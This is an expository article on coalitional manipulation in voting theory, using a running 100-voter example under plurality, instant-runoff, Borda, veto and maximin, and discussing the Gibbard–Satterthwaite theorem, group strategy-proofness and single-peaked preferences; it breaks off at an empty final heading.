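# Coalitional manipulation of elections: how to tell whether a group of voters could change the winner

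## Ballots, voting rules and the sincere winner

In voting theory, coalitional manipulation means that a group of voters cast ballots that misstate their preferences, and so elect a candidate whom all of them prefer to the winner of an honest vote. Voting theory is a branch of mathematics and economics that studies procedures for turning many people's preferences into one decision. Much of it descends from an argument in eighteenth-century France between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet over who should win when there are more than two candidates and the voters disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, that argument is still unsettled, and different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. The first step in finding out whether a group could change an election's winner is therefore to determine who would win under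 the rule in force if everybody voted honestly.

### Rankings, ballots and ties

The candidates are the options, whether or not they are people. Each voter has a complete ranking of the candidates from best to worst, without ties. A>B>C means that the voter likes A best, B second and C least. There are six possible rankings of three candidates and twenty-four of four. The profile is the list of all the voters' rankings.

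The profile records the voters' preferences, but the ballot a voter submits may differ from them. A sincere ballot states the voter's true preferences. If the ballot has room for only one name, a sincere ballot names the voter's favourite.

A voting rule is a procedure that selects one winner for every possible set of ballots. Candidates can tie, so the rule must include a way to break ties. A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike cannot always choose a single winner. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives the smallest example, in which there are two voters and two candidates, and each candidate gets one vote. Choosing a winner then requires something arbitrary, such as alphabetical order or a chair's casting vote.

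The tie-breaking rule can determine whether a voter gains by voting insincerely. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh describe an election with three voters in which the candidate with the most votes wins and ties go to the candidate whose letter comes first in the alphabet. Voter 1 votes for a, voter 2 votes for b, and voter 3 has the ranking c>b>a. If voter 3 votes for c, all three candidates have one vote and a wins the tie, which is voter 3's least preferred outcome. If voter 3 votes for b instead, b wins with two votes. If ties went to the last letter rather than the first, c would win the three-way tie and voter 3 would have no reason to vote insincerely.

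The current winner is the candidate whom the rule elects when every voter casts a sincere ballot.

### One profile, three winners

The running example is an electorate of 100 voters choosing among A, B and C.

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 40 | A>B>C |
| 35 | C>B>A |
| 25 | B>C>A |

Under plurality, each ballot counts as one vote for the candidate it ranks first, and the candidate with the most votes wins. A has 40 votes, C has 35 and B has 25, so A wins, although 60 of the 100 voters put A last. Plurality ignores everything on a ballot below first place, and Grossi sees this as the root cause of its problems with more than two candidates.

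The two-round system holds a second vote between the two candidates with the most first places, unless one candidate already has more than half. Instant-runoff voting, also called ranked-choice voting or the Hare rule, needs only one set of ranked ballots. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the next surviving candidate on it, and repeats until someone has a majority. In the running example, B is eliminated, all 25 of B's ballots go to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The two-round system gives the same result here, as it always does with three candidates if voters stick to their rankings, because eliminating the last of three leaves the top two.

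With four candidates, the two-round system and instant-runoff voting can elect different winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 19 voters, in which 7 rank A>B>C>D, 5 rank B>C>D>A, 4 rank D>B>C>A and 3 rank C>D>A>B. The two-round system sends A and B to the second round, where A wins by 10 to 9. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C first, which raises D from 4 first places to 7. It then eliminates B, who has 5, and D beats A by 12 to 7. If candidates tie for last place during the elimination, some versions of instant-runoff voting drop all of them and others drop only one, so a complete description of the rule must specify how it handles ties.

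Borda's rule uses the whole ranking. A candidate gets one point for every candidate the voter ranks lower, so with m candidates a first place is worth m−1 points and a last place 0. In the running example, B gets 75 points from the 75 voters who put B second and 50 from the 25 who put B first. B wins with 125 points, ahead of C with 95 and A with 80. Under veto, each voter votes against one candidate, which for a sincere voter is the one they rank last. The candidate with the fewest votes against wins. A has 60 votes against, C has 40 and B has none, so B wins again.

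Another approach compares the candidates two at a time. B beats A by 60 to 40, since only the 40 voters who put A first rank A above B. B also beats C, by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 60 to 40. A candidate whom a strict majority prefers to each other candidate, taken one at a time, is the Condorcet winner, and here that is B. (Borda's totals add up the same pairwise numbers: B's 60 and 65 make 125. This is why a candidate with one huge margin can win under Borda despite losing some other comparison.)

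Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each time by 2 to 1. Maximin can be used whether or not there is a Condorcet winner. It scores each candidate by the number of votes they get in their worst pairwise comparison and elects the candidate with the highest score. A Condorcet winner always wins under maximin, because only a Condorcet winner has the support of more than half the voters in every comparison. In the running example, B's worst result is 60, A's is 40 and C's is 35.

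| Voting rule | A | B | C | Current winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality (first places) | 40 | 25 | 35 | A |
| Two-round system and instant-runoff voting (final count) | 40 | out | 60 | C |
| Borda (points) | 80 | 125 | 95 | B |
| Veto (votes against) | 60 | 0 | 40 | B |
| Maximin (worst comparison) | 40 | 60 | 35 | B |

Whether the election is open to manipulation therefore depends on the voting rule as well as the profile, and so does the candidate a group would have to unseat. Under plurality that candidate is A, and under instant-runoff voting it is C.

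### One voter against Borda's rule

A single voter can sometimes change the winner. *Manipulation and Strategic Voting* (Meir, 2016) gives an example with three voters, four candidates and Borda's rule. Two voters rank b>a>c>d and the third ranks a>b>c>d. If all three vote sincerely, b gets 3+3+2 = 8 points and a gets 2+2+3 = 7, so b wins.

Now suppose the third voter submits a>c>d>b while the other two ballots stay the same. Candidate a still has 7 points, b falls to 6, c rises to 4 and d rises to 1, so a, the third voter's favourite, wins. The third voter already ranked a first and could not give a more points, so the gain comes entirely from ranking b, the only serious rival, below two candidates who had no chance. The milder lie a>c>b>d would have been riskier, because it leaves a and b tied on 7 points and the tie-break then decides the winner.

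An individual manipulation is a change of ballot by one voter that gives that voter a winner they prefer. In course slides, Shah quotes Borda's answer to critics: "My scheme is intended only for honest men!"

Conitzer and Walsh use "manipulation" as a technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences, with no reproach implied. Sincere voting can even leave every voter worse off than manipulation would. *Towards less manipulable voting systems* (Durand, 2015) gives an example that uses the veto rule, with 25 voters, 26 candidates named a to z, and alphabetical tie-breaking. Every voter ranks z first, y second, and so on down to a. If they vote sincerely, they all veto a. The other 25 candidates then tie with no vetoes, and b wins the alphabetical tie-break, although every voter ranks b second to last. If one voter vetoes b instead of a, c wins, and all 25 voters are better off.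 Durand also distinguishes manipulation, which is something voters do, from manipulability, which means that manipulation would work if they tried it. An election can therefore be manipulable even if everyone voted sincerely.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Borda's rule is easy to manipulate, but every acceptable voting rule sometimes lets a voter gain by casting an insincere ballot. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s.

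The exact statement goes as follows. Take a voting rule f that accepts every possible combination of rankings and names one winner without using chance. Suppose that at least three candidates are electable, meaning that each of the three wins for some set of ballots. Suppose also that no voter is a dictator, meaning a voter whose highest-ranked electable candidate wins no matter how the others vote. Then there is at least one profile R in which some voter i has a ballot R′ᵢ such that

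f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) ≻ᵢ f(R).

Here R₋ᵢ denotes the sincere ballots of everyone else, and x ≻ᵢ y means that voter i truly prefers x to y. In words, there is at least one profile in which some voter gets a winner they prefer by voting insincerely while everyone else votes sincerely.

Some versions of the theorem, including the one in Conitzer and Walsh, require that every candidate be able to win. Endriss (2019), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, points out that three possible winners are enough. The theorem therefore still applies if the ballot also includes a fourth candidate who can never win.

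The theorem needs all of its conditions. With two candidates, majority voting is safe because a voter who prefers the loser is already voting for the loser, and switching would only help the other side. A dictatorship is also safe, since the dictator gets what she wants by voting honestly and nobody else's ballot has any effect. In Meir's statement of the theorem, a rule is immune to individual manipulation if and only if it is dictatorial or has at most two possible winners. The "if" half is slightly too broad. A rule that elects whichever of two candidates gets *fewer* votes has only two possible winners, but a voter can gain under it by voting for the candidate she likes less.

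A voting rule can use chance to prevent manipulation. If an official draws one ballot at random and its top candidate wins, nobody can gain by lying. But Durand reports a later result by Gibbard that this lottery is the only rule immune to manipulation that treats all voters equally and always elects a unanimous favourite.

The theorem also depends on voters being free to hold any ranking. Suppose instead that the candidates stand along a line from left to right, and that each voter likes candidates less the further they lie from the voter's favourite in either direction. Then a rule that orders the voters by their favourites and elects the middle voter's favourite is immune to manipulation. The running example fits this pattern, with B between A and C, and the middle voter's favourite is B. Conitzer and Walsh are rightly cautious about relying on this, because nobody can make voters' preferences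 fit the pattern, and a rule that rejects ballots that don't fit it forces some voters to misreport.

Gibbard's theorem, from *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), is broader than the statement above. It covers any procedure in which each participant chooses an action from a list and the combination of choices determines the outcome. He calls such a procedure a game form, meaning a game without the participants' utilities attached to its outcomes. A dominant strategy is an action that serves a participant at least as well as any other, whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that only a trivial game form, one with a dictator or with fewer than three possible outcomes, guarantees every participant a dominant strategy whatever their preferences. Satterthwaite's 1975 theorem applies only to ranked ballots, so Durand calls Gibbard's earlier result the stronger of the two.

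The difference matters for approval voting, in which each voter approves as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Suppose a voter ranks the candidates a>b>c, there are two other voters, and ties are broken alphabetically. If one of the others approves b and c and the other approves all three candidates, the first voter should approve only a, which creates a three-way tie that a wins. Approving b as well would elect b. But if one of the others approves only c and the other approves b and c, then approving only a elects c, while approving a and b elects b. Both ballots are honest, since neither favours a worse candidate over a better one. But no ballot is best in both situations, so even with approval ballots the voter has to guess what the others will do.

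The theorem guarantees only that at least one profile is manipulable. With 100 voters and three candidates there are 6¹⁰⁰ profiles, roughly 6.5 × 10⁷⁷. The theorem applies equally to a rule that is manipulable in one of them and to a rule that is manipulable in nearly all of them, so it gives no reason to prefer plurality, Borda or instant-runoff voting to the others. Meir raises the possibility that people could live with manipulable profiles if they were rare enough.

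The theorem also does not identify which voters could manipulate a given election. In the running example, no single voter can get a better winner under any of the rules in the table. A leads C by five votes under plurality, and B leads C by 30 points under Borda. Under instant-runoff voting, B comes last in the first count, ten votes behind the next-lowest candidate, and C then beats A by 20 votes. One voter cannot overcome these margins. A few dozen voters acting together might, but the theorem does not settle what such a group could achieve in this election.

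## What makes an election coalitionally manipulable

Under plurality, six voters are enough to change the winner of the running example. Sincere ballots give A 40 votes, C 35 and B 25. The 25 voters who put B first rank the candidates B>C>A, so they prefer C to A. If six of them vote for C instead, C wins with 41 votes to A's 40 and B's 19, and the six get their second choice instead of their last. Five votes would only tie C with A at 40, so C would win only if the tie-break favoured C.

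The 35 voters who rank C>B>A could make B win instead of A. If 16 of them vote for B, B gets 41 votes, A gets 40 and C gets 19.

According to Durand, Mathieu and Noirie in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?*, left-wing voters in France discovered only after the 2002 presidential election that they could probably have kept the main right-wing candidate out by voting together for the main left-wing one. In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) interprets manipulability both as a vulnerability to strategic voting before an election and as a source of regret afterwards for people who voted sincerely.

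### The test, step by step

The same reasoning applies to any profile and any voting rule.

1. Find the current winner, w, by applying the rule to everybody's sincere ballots.
2. Pick a challenger, c, who can be any other candidate.
3. Separate the voters who prefer c to w from those who prefer w to c. The first group are the supporters of c and the second are the outsiders. Since rankings have no ties, every voter belongs to exactly one group.
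4. Keep the outsiders' ballots sincere.
5. Ask whether the supporters have any ballots that would elect c when counted together with the outsiders' ballots.
6. If they don't, go back to step 2 and try another challenger.

The profile is coalitionally manipulable under that rule if the answer in step 5 is yes for at least one challenger, and immune otherwise. *On the Manipulability of Voting Systems* (Durand, Mathieu and Noirie, 2012) defines coalitional manipulability in essentially these words.

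In symbols, let R be the profile and f the voting rule, so that w = f(R). For a challenger c, let S be the supporters of c and O the outsiders. The profile is coalitionally manipulable if, for some c other than w, the supporters have ballots R′ₛ such that

f(R′ₛ, Rₒ) = c.

Ballots need not be rankings. To cover approval voting and similar rules, Durand and colleagues add a function that turns each voter's preferences into the ballot that counts as sincere. Rₒ then stands for the outsiders' sincere ballots, and R′ₛ can be any ballots the rule accepts. (In the language of game theory, a profile is immune exactly when sincere voting is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that no group can change its ballots to the benefit of all its members.)

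Many papers use a different formulation, which does without the challenger and the two groups. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, starts from a second set of ballots Q, with one ballot for each voter, and calls it a target profile. The profile R is coalitionally manipulable if there is a target profile Q that elects someone else, and every voter whose ballot changed prefers the new winner:

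f(Q) ≠ f(R), and if Qᵢ ≠ Rᵢ then f(Q) ≻ᵢ f(R).

The two definitions always agree. If the step-by-step test finds ballots that elect c, those ballots and the outsiders' sincere ballots together form a profile Q that elects c instead of w. Only supporters of c have changed their ballots, so everyone who changed prefers c to w, and Q meets Durand's condition. Conversely, suppose a target profile Q meets Durand's condition, and let c be its winner. Everyone whose ballot changed prefers c to w and is therefore a supporter of c. So the outsiders' ballots are the same in Q as in R, and the supporters' ballots in Q are the kind step 5 asks for.

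The step-by-step version is better for finding a manipulation, and the target profile is better for checking a proposed one. For example, if six A-voters switched to C, C would win by 41 votes to 34, but this would not be a manipulation because those six voters prefer A to C.

Immunity can also be defined directly. A profile is immune if, whenever some voters change their ballots and this changes the winner, at least one of them does not prefer the new winner. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (Basile, Rao and Rao, 2022) uses a condition of this form and shows that it is equivalent to a definition that explicitly mentions the coalition.

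### What each part of the definition does

**The sincere winner is the benchmark.** Suppose that 60 voters prefer X and 40 prefer Y, but 15 of X's voters mark the wrong box, so Y wins by 55 to 45. If the benchmark were the winner of the ballots actually cast, those 15 voters would count as manipulating the election if they voted honestly. When the benchmark is the sincere winner, X, they would only be correcting a mistake.

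It follows that the test needs the voters' preferences, which the ballots may not reveal. Suppose an observer of the running example sees 40 votes for A, 41 for C and 19 for B. Any six of the 41 C-voters might really have had the ranking B>C>A, in which case A would have won an honest vote. It is equally possible that all 41 were sincere. Dey, Misra and Narahari (2014), in *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections*, study this reverse problem, and they look only for "possible" manipulators because a voter can always claim to have voted truthfully. Somebody who has only the ballots must either assume that they are sincere or learn the voters' preferences in some other way. (Readers of that paper should note that its "current winner" is the winner of the ballots cast. It calls the winner of an honest vote the "actual winner".)

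**Membership depends only on whether a voter prefers c to w.** A voter who ranks c ninth and w tenth is as much a supporter of c as a voter who ranks c first. If only voters whose favourite is C could join the coalition for C, the coalition in the running example would be the 35 voters who already vote for C. They can't give C any more votes, and the 25 who vote for B can't give B any more, so the profile would wrongly count as immune. Some restriction is still needed, because all 100 voters together can elect any candidate who is able to win at all. Without one, every profile would be manipulable under every rule with more than one possible winner.

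The coalitions for different challengers can overlap. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy (2019), in *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules*, point out that with m candidates there are m−1 coalitions to consider, one for each challenger. Half of the m! possible rankings put a given challenger above the winner. If A wins among three candidates, voters who rank them B>C>A or C>B>A belong to both coalitions. In the running example, the coalitions for B and C are the same 60 people. They all want A to lose but disagree about who should win instead, so the test takes one challenger at a time. If six B-voters switched to C while 16 C-voters switched to B, B would have 35 votes and C 25, and A would still win with 40.

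**Some supporters may vote sincerely.** Of the 60 supporters of C, 54 can keep their sincere ballots. If all 60 had to name someone other than their favourite, the 35 C-voters would have to desert C, who could then get at most 25 votes. B could get at most 35. Neither would reach A's 40, and the test would again miss both manipulations. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, treat a member's commitment to a truthful ballot as part of the coalition's plan. (In their paper, "outsiders" means everyone who is not in the coalition, including supporters of the challenger who have not joined it.)

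This part of the definition also greatly reduces the number of coalitions to check. An electorate of 100 voters contains about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible coalitions, but if any group of supporters can elect c, the full group can too. For example, if six of 60 supporters can elect c, all 60 can do so with the other 54 voting sincerely. The test therefore only needs to cover the full group of supporters for each losing candidate, which means two groups when there are three candidates.

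**The outsiders' ballots and preferences stay fixed.** If outsiders could change their ballots too, they might help the coalition, which would then not be changing the winner by itself. They might also respond with their own manipulation, and the coalition might respond in turn, leaving no definite outcome to test. Their preferences stay fixed because the definition is about voting rather than persuasion. It therefore excludes a campaign that leads six A-voters to like C best, even though C would then win by 41 votes to 34.

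The supporters' preferences stay fixed as well, although some papers obscure this by calling ballots "preferences". Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy write that the coalition's members "change their preferences", and one of their examples mixes up the true ranking and the insincere ballot. Scaled up to nine voters, five rank A>B>C and four rank B>A>C. Under Borda's rule, A wins with 14 points to B's 13. If the four vote B>C>A instead, A drops to 10 points, C gets 4, and B wins with 13. The paper reverses this switch, giving B>C>A as the true ranking and B>A>C as the insincere ballot.

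**The supporters may use any ballots.** Step 5 does not cover how the supporters would find the right ballots or agree on them. Durand and colleagues describe the manipulators as omnipotent, since they know everything about the election and can coordinate their votes perfectly. A negative result therefore rules out every plan, which makes it much stronger than a positive result, which shows only that suitable ballots exist.

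### Two candidates and majority voting

With two candidates, neither a single voter nor a coalition can manipulate majority voting. Everyone who prefers the losing candidate already votes for that candidate, so switching or abstaining would only reduce the candidate's votes.

A third candidate removes this protection. Under plurality, some supporters of c may be voting for the third candidate, and c can gain their votes. In the running example, C can gain votes from the 25 B-voters and needs only six of them to win.

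An election with only two candidates can still be manipulable, for example if the rule elects whichever candidate gets fewer votes. Basile and colleagues prove that when voters are free to hold any ranking, a rule that chooses between two outcomes is immune to coalitional manipulation in every profile exactly when it is monotone. For voters without ties in their rankings, this means that extra support never makes a winner lose. Majority voting is monotone, and so is a rule under which a proposal needs two thirds of the votes.

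### Other versions of the definition

Some papers also count it as manipulation when no member of the coalition is worse off and at least one is better off. Basile and colleagues call this "weak" manipulation, and they call it "strong" when every member gains. A rule that excludes strong manipulation is called *weakly* group strategy-proof, and one that also excludes weak manipulation is called *strongly* group strategy-proof. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) explains that the stricter standard accounts for voters who may change their ballots to help others without gaining anything themselves.

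The two standards differ only if voters can be indifferent between the old result and the new one. This can happen when voters like some candidates equally, or when they elect a committee and find two committees equally good. When voters have complete rankings without ties and the rule elects a single winner, nobody is indifferent between c and w, so both standards give the same answer.

Suppose that 45 voters prefer X, 40 prefer Y, and 15 are indifferent and abstain. X wins by 45 to 40. If six of the indifferent voters turn out for Y, Y wins by 46 to 45. Y's voters gain and the six lose nothing, so even majority voting between two candidates fails the stricter standard. Basile and colleagues cite a theorem that, with at least three voters and two possible outcomes, any rule meeting this standard must have one outcome that wins as soon as a single voter prefers it. Ruling out favours between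 voters is therefore very restrictive, which is a good reason to prefer the standard on which every member must gain.

Ties need separate treatment because Grossi defines manipulability only for rules that always name a single winner. If a rule can declare A and C joint winners, the definition must also specify whether a voter with the ranking A>B>C prefers that result to a win for B, and the ranking does not settle this. Some computer scientists avoid the question by counting a manipulation as successful if the coalition's candidate is among the tied winners. *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots* (2015) uses this as its standard model. In the running example, five B-voters can bring C level with A but six are needed to put C ahead, so this convention reduces the number needed by one. Making the tie-break part of the voting rule removes the ambiguity. C then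 needs six B-voters if ties are broken alphabetically, and five if they go to the candidate whose letter comes last.

Other papers work with shares of the electorate instead of whole voters. This is usually harmless in a large election, but it can produce manipulations that no actual group of voters could carry out. Durand's 2025 paper gives an example with eight voters and a rule that awards 7 points for first place, 6 for second and none for third. Three voters rank A>C>B and five rank B>A>C. A wins with 51 points to B's 35 and C's 18. Nobody prefers C to A, so only the five supporters of B could form a coalition.

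The five should all put B first, which gives B 35 points. The outsiders give A 21 points and C 18. If two of the five put A second and three put C second, A has 33 points but C has 36 and wins. If three put A second and two put C second, C has 30 but A has 39 and wins. The coalition would need a split between these two, which is impossible with five voters. With four times as many voters of each kind, it becomes possible. If nine of the twenty supporters of B put A second and eleven put C second, B wins with 140 points against 138 each for A and C. So the percentages alone do not always determine whether a profile is manipulable.

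A voting rule as a whole can also be called manipulable. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy call a rule coalitionally manipulable if it is manipulable in at least one profile, and they define the term separately for the outcome of a single election. A single voter counts as a coalition, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every non-dictatorial rule with three or more possible winners is manipulable. Borda's rule is therefore manipulable, but a particular election held under it may not be.

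A more informative way to compare two rules is by the set of profiles in which each is manipulable. Durand and colleagues count one rule as at most as manipulable as another if every profile that is manipulable under the first is also manipulable under the second. The first rule's manipulability rate is then no higher than the second's in any probability model. If each rule is manipulable in some profile where the other is immune, this method cannot rank them, and one has to compare their rates.

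### When the coalition is fixed in advance

Computer scientists often use "coalitional manipulation" for a different problem. In *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?*, Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm start with a set of known votes, a set of manipulators who have yet to vote, and a candidate p. In the constructive version of the problem, they ask whether the manipulators can cast their votes so that p wins. In the destructive version, the manipulators want only to stop a named candidate from winning. The votes may have weights, so that a voter of weight 5 counts as five voters who all vote the same way.

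Neither version includes the manipulators' true preferences, as Dey and colleagues also observe. The answer therefore doesn't depend on who would have won a sincere vote, or on whether the manipulators would like the result. In the running example, suppose the 40 A-voters are the manipulators and p is C. Under plurality the answer is yes, since C would win with 75 votes. But these voters rank C last, so voting for C would not be a coalitional manipulation under the step-by-step test. The answer can also be yes with sincere ballots, as when p is A and the same 40 voters only have to vote for their favourite.

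The destructive version is no closer to the preference-based definition, because defeating a candidate can leave a member of the coalition worse off. A voter with the ranking B>A>C who helps to defeat A might end up with C. The 60 supporters of B and C don't face this risk because they all put A last.

We can nevertheless solve the preference-based problem by finding the current winner and then solving one constructive problem for each challenger c. In each of these problems, the manipulators are the supporters of c, the known votes are the outsiders' sincere ballots, and p is c. The profile is coalitionally manipulable exactly when the answer to at least one of these m−1 problems is yes. Conitzer and colleagues use the same argument to show that testing the candidates one by one multiplies the work by at most the number of candidates. A fast method for the constructive problem therefore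 also decides quickly whether a profile is manipulable, although the constructive problem is computationally hard for some voting rules.

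## How coalitions differ from single voters and from sincere voting

A single voter counts as a coalition, so any profile that one voter can manipulate is coalitionally manipulable. The converse is false. Under plurality, no single voter can change the winner in the running example, but six B-voters acting together can.

Under plurality, a voter who prefers the challenger to the current winner is not already voting for the winner, so her switch adds one vote to the challenger and takes none from the winner. It can change the result only if the winner leads by one vote or has won on a tie-break, which is rare in big elections. Durand and colleagues cite theory and analyses of real elections to support the view that, under any reasonable rule, a single voter in a large electorate is unlikely to be decisive.

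Coalitions keep their power as the electorate grows. If every group in the running example were 1,000 times larger, A would lead C by 5,000 votes. A lone voter would be even further from changing the result, but 5,001 of the 25,000 B-voters could still elect C. That is about 5% of the electorate, compared with 6% before. In a model with infinitely many voters, where only percentages count, no individual could change the winner, so every rule would pass a test for individual manipulation, however easily groups could exploit it. Arribillaga and colleagues observe that many rules do well in tests on single voters only because a single voter has so little influence.

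### Whole rules instead of single elections

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no profile allows manipulation by a single voter, and group strategy-proof if no profile allows manipulation by a coalition. Group strategy-proofness implies strategy-proofness.

When voters may hold any ranking and at least three candidates can win, a voting rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is group strategy-proof. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, only dictatorships are strategy-proof. Dictatorships are also group strategy-proof, as Arribillaga and colleagues explain, because a coalition that changes the winner must include the dictator, whose favourite already wins.

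This equivalence is of little use in judging a particular election. It means only that if a coalition can manipulate a rule in at least one profile, a single voter can also manipulate it in at least one profile, possibly a different one. Under plurality, a single voter can manipulate only when the margin is one vote or less, and in the running example only a larger coalition can.

### When voters cannot hold every ranking

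If voters' preferences are known to follow a pattern, some rules are strategy-proof but not group strategy-proof. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla vote on a park and a library, and each project goes ahead if at least two of them vote for it. The candidates are the four possible outcomes, and the voters rank them as follows.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | park only | neither | both | library only |
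| Ben | library only | neither | both | park only |
| Carla | both | park only | library only | neither |

With sincere ballots, Ann and Carla vote for the park, Ben and Carla vote for the library, and both projects go ahead. Ann cannot improve on this alone. If she withdraws her vote for the park, only the library goes ahead, which is her worst outcome. Ben is in the same position with his vote for the library. But if both withdraw these votes, each project has only one vote and neither goes ahead, which Ann and Ben both prefer to getting both projects.

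These preferences are separable: whether a voter wants one project does not depend on whether the other goes ahead. The rule is a form of voting by quota, in which a project needs a fixed number of votes to go ahead. *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) surveys what economists know about such cases. With separable preferences, voting by quota is the only strategy-proof rule that treats all voters alike, treats all projects alike and can produce every outcome, but groups can still manipulate it.

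Two sets of conditions rule out this gap. *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties* (Le Breton and Zaporozhets, 2007) uses one called richness. A set of permitted rankings is rich if, whenever one ranking in it puts y above x and some ranking in it puts y first, the set also contains a ranking that puts y first and keeps x above everything x was above in the original ranking. On a rich set, every strategy-proof rule is group strategy-proof.

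The proof is short when rankings have no ties. Suppose the rule is strategy-proof, x wins the sincere vote, and some coalition that prefers y to x can cast ballots that elect y.

1. Start from the sincere ballots and replace each member's ranking, one at a time, with the ranking that richness supplies. The winner must remain x. If a replacement made some z win instead, a voter would have a reason to lie. A voter with the old ranking would submit the new one if she had z above x, and a voter with the new ranking would submit the old one if she had z below x.
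2. Now start from the coalition's ballots that elect y, and replace them one at a time with the same new rankings. The winner must remain y, because a member who ranks y first and loses it could get it back by submitting her earlier ballot.
3. Both sequences end with the same set of ballots, so x and y would both have to win, which is impossible.

The set of all rankings is rich, and so is the set of all single-peaked rankings along a given line. A set of only three rankings can also be rich, such as a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b, which together produce a majority cycle. Separable preferences are not rich, and neither are the preferences of voters who compare points on a map purely by distance.

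Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010) gave a different condition, sequential inclusion, in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*. Take any two candidates y and z, and suppose Ann and Ben are among the voters who prefer y to z. Ann precedes Ben if Ben ranks y above every candidate that Ann ranks no higher than z. Sequential inclusion requires that, of any two voters who prefer y to z, at least one precedes the other. It also rules out cycles in which each voter precedes the next but the next does not precede them.

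A coalition of two shows why this works. Suppose Ann precedes Ben, their joint lie changes the winner from z to y, and Ann changes her ballot first. Under a strategy-proof rule, she ranks the new winner no higher than z, since otherwise she would have gained alone. Ben therefore prefers y to this new winner. When he changes his ballot, y wins and he gains alone, which strategy-proofness rules out.

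The park and library example fails the sequential inclusion test. Ann ranks "library only" below "both", but Ben ranks it first, so she does not precede him, and he does not precede her for the same reason. Barberà and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 survey that sequential inclusion is a strong condition. However, every profile with only three candidates satisfies it, so a rule that prevents manipulation by individuals but not by groups needs at least four possible outcomes, which is the number in the park and library example.

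In some other restricted settings, too, every strategy-proof rule is group strategy-proof. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) shows this for the siting of a public facility that some voters want near a particular spot and others want far from one.

### Single-peaked preferences

The best-known restriction on voters' rankings is single-peakedness. A ranking is single-peaked on a left-to-right axis if it never places a candidate below both of two others who stand on either side of that candidate. The running example is single-peaked on the axis A–B–C.

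That alone does not make an election safe, since six B-voters can still overturn the plurality result in the running example. It also does not protect every rule that looks like a compromise. If three voters want to spend 10, 20 and 60 and the rule takes the average, the result is 30. The voter who wants 20 can claim to want 0 and bring the result down to about 23.

Duncan Black showed that with an odd number of voters, the favourite of the middle voter along the axis wins every pairwise majority comparison. According to Weymark (2011), Black also showed that choosing this candidate is strategy-proof.

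The argument extends to groups. Let m be the middle voter's favourite, and suppose a coalition wants a candidate c, to the right of m, to win. Anyone whose favourite is m or further left prefers m to c, so every coalition member's favourite is to the right of m. If the members all report favourites to the right of m, the middle favourite is still m. If some report m or a candidate further left, the middle favourite either stays at m or moves left, away from c. The same argument applies, with left and right swapped, if the coalition wants a candidate to the left of m.

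It follows that every Condorcet rule (one that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one) is immune to coalitional manipulation if the number of voters is odd, the axis is known in advance, and the rule accepts only ballots that are single-peaked on that axis. Under these conditions the submitted ballots always have a Condorcet winner, the median of the voters' reported favourites along the axis, so all Condorcet rules give the same result.

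Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that, like plurality, ask each voter only for a favourite. With n voters, the rule can add n−1 fixed favourites and elect the middle one of the resulting 2n−1. That total is always odd, so there is a middle favourite even when the number of voters is even. With 100 voters, 50 fixed favourites at the left end and 49 at the right end, the winner is the 50th voter's favourite, counting from the left, which is B in the running example. Barberà and colleagues note that all the rules in this family are group strategy-proof, and that no other strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences treats voters alike and allows every candidate to win.

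The protection disappears if voters can submit any ranking. Under a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant-runoff voting, B wins a sincere vote in the running example. If 11 of the 35 C>B>A voters submit C>A>B instead, A beats B by 51 to 49, B still beats C by 65 to 35, and C still beats A by 60 to 40, so there is no Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff voting then eliminates B, who has 25 first places, and C wins. The 11 voters get their favourite by submitting a ranking that is not single-peaked on this axis.

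With a small electorate, one voter can do the same. Durand and colleagues give an example in which three voters rank a>c>b, b>c>a and c>a>b. Candidate c is the Condorcet winner, and the profile is single-peaked on the axis a–c–b. If the first voter submits a>b>c, the ballots form a cycle. If the rule then elects a, the first voter has succeeded. If it elects b or c, a similar profile exists in which another voter succeeds. So every Condorcet rule for three voters and three candidates has a manipulable profile of this kind.

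Durand and colleagues report that Blin and Satterthwaite, writing about Black's rule, stressed that the immunity result needs both the preferences and the ballots to be single-peaked on an order fixed beforehand. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011), in *Manipulation and Single‐Peakedness*, proved that if preferences are single-peaked on some order but the rule does not use a particular order specified in advance, only a dictatorship is group strategy-proof. Most real ranked ballots accept any ranking, so an electorate that divides neatly from left to right should still be tested for coalitional manipulation.

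### Sincere voting as an equilibrium

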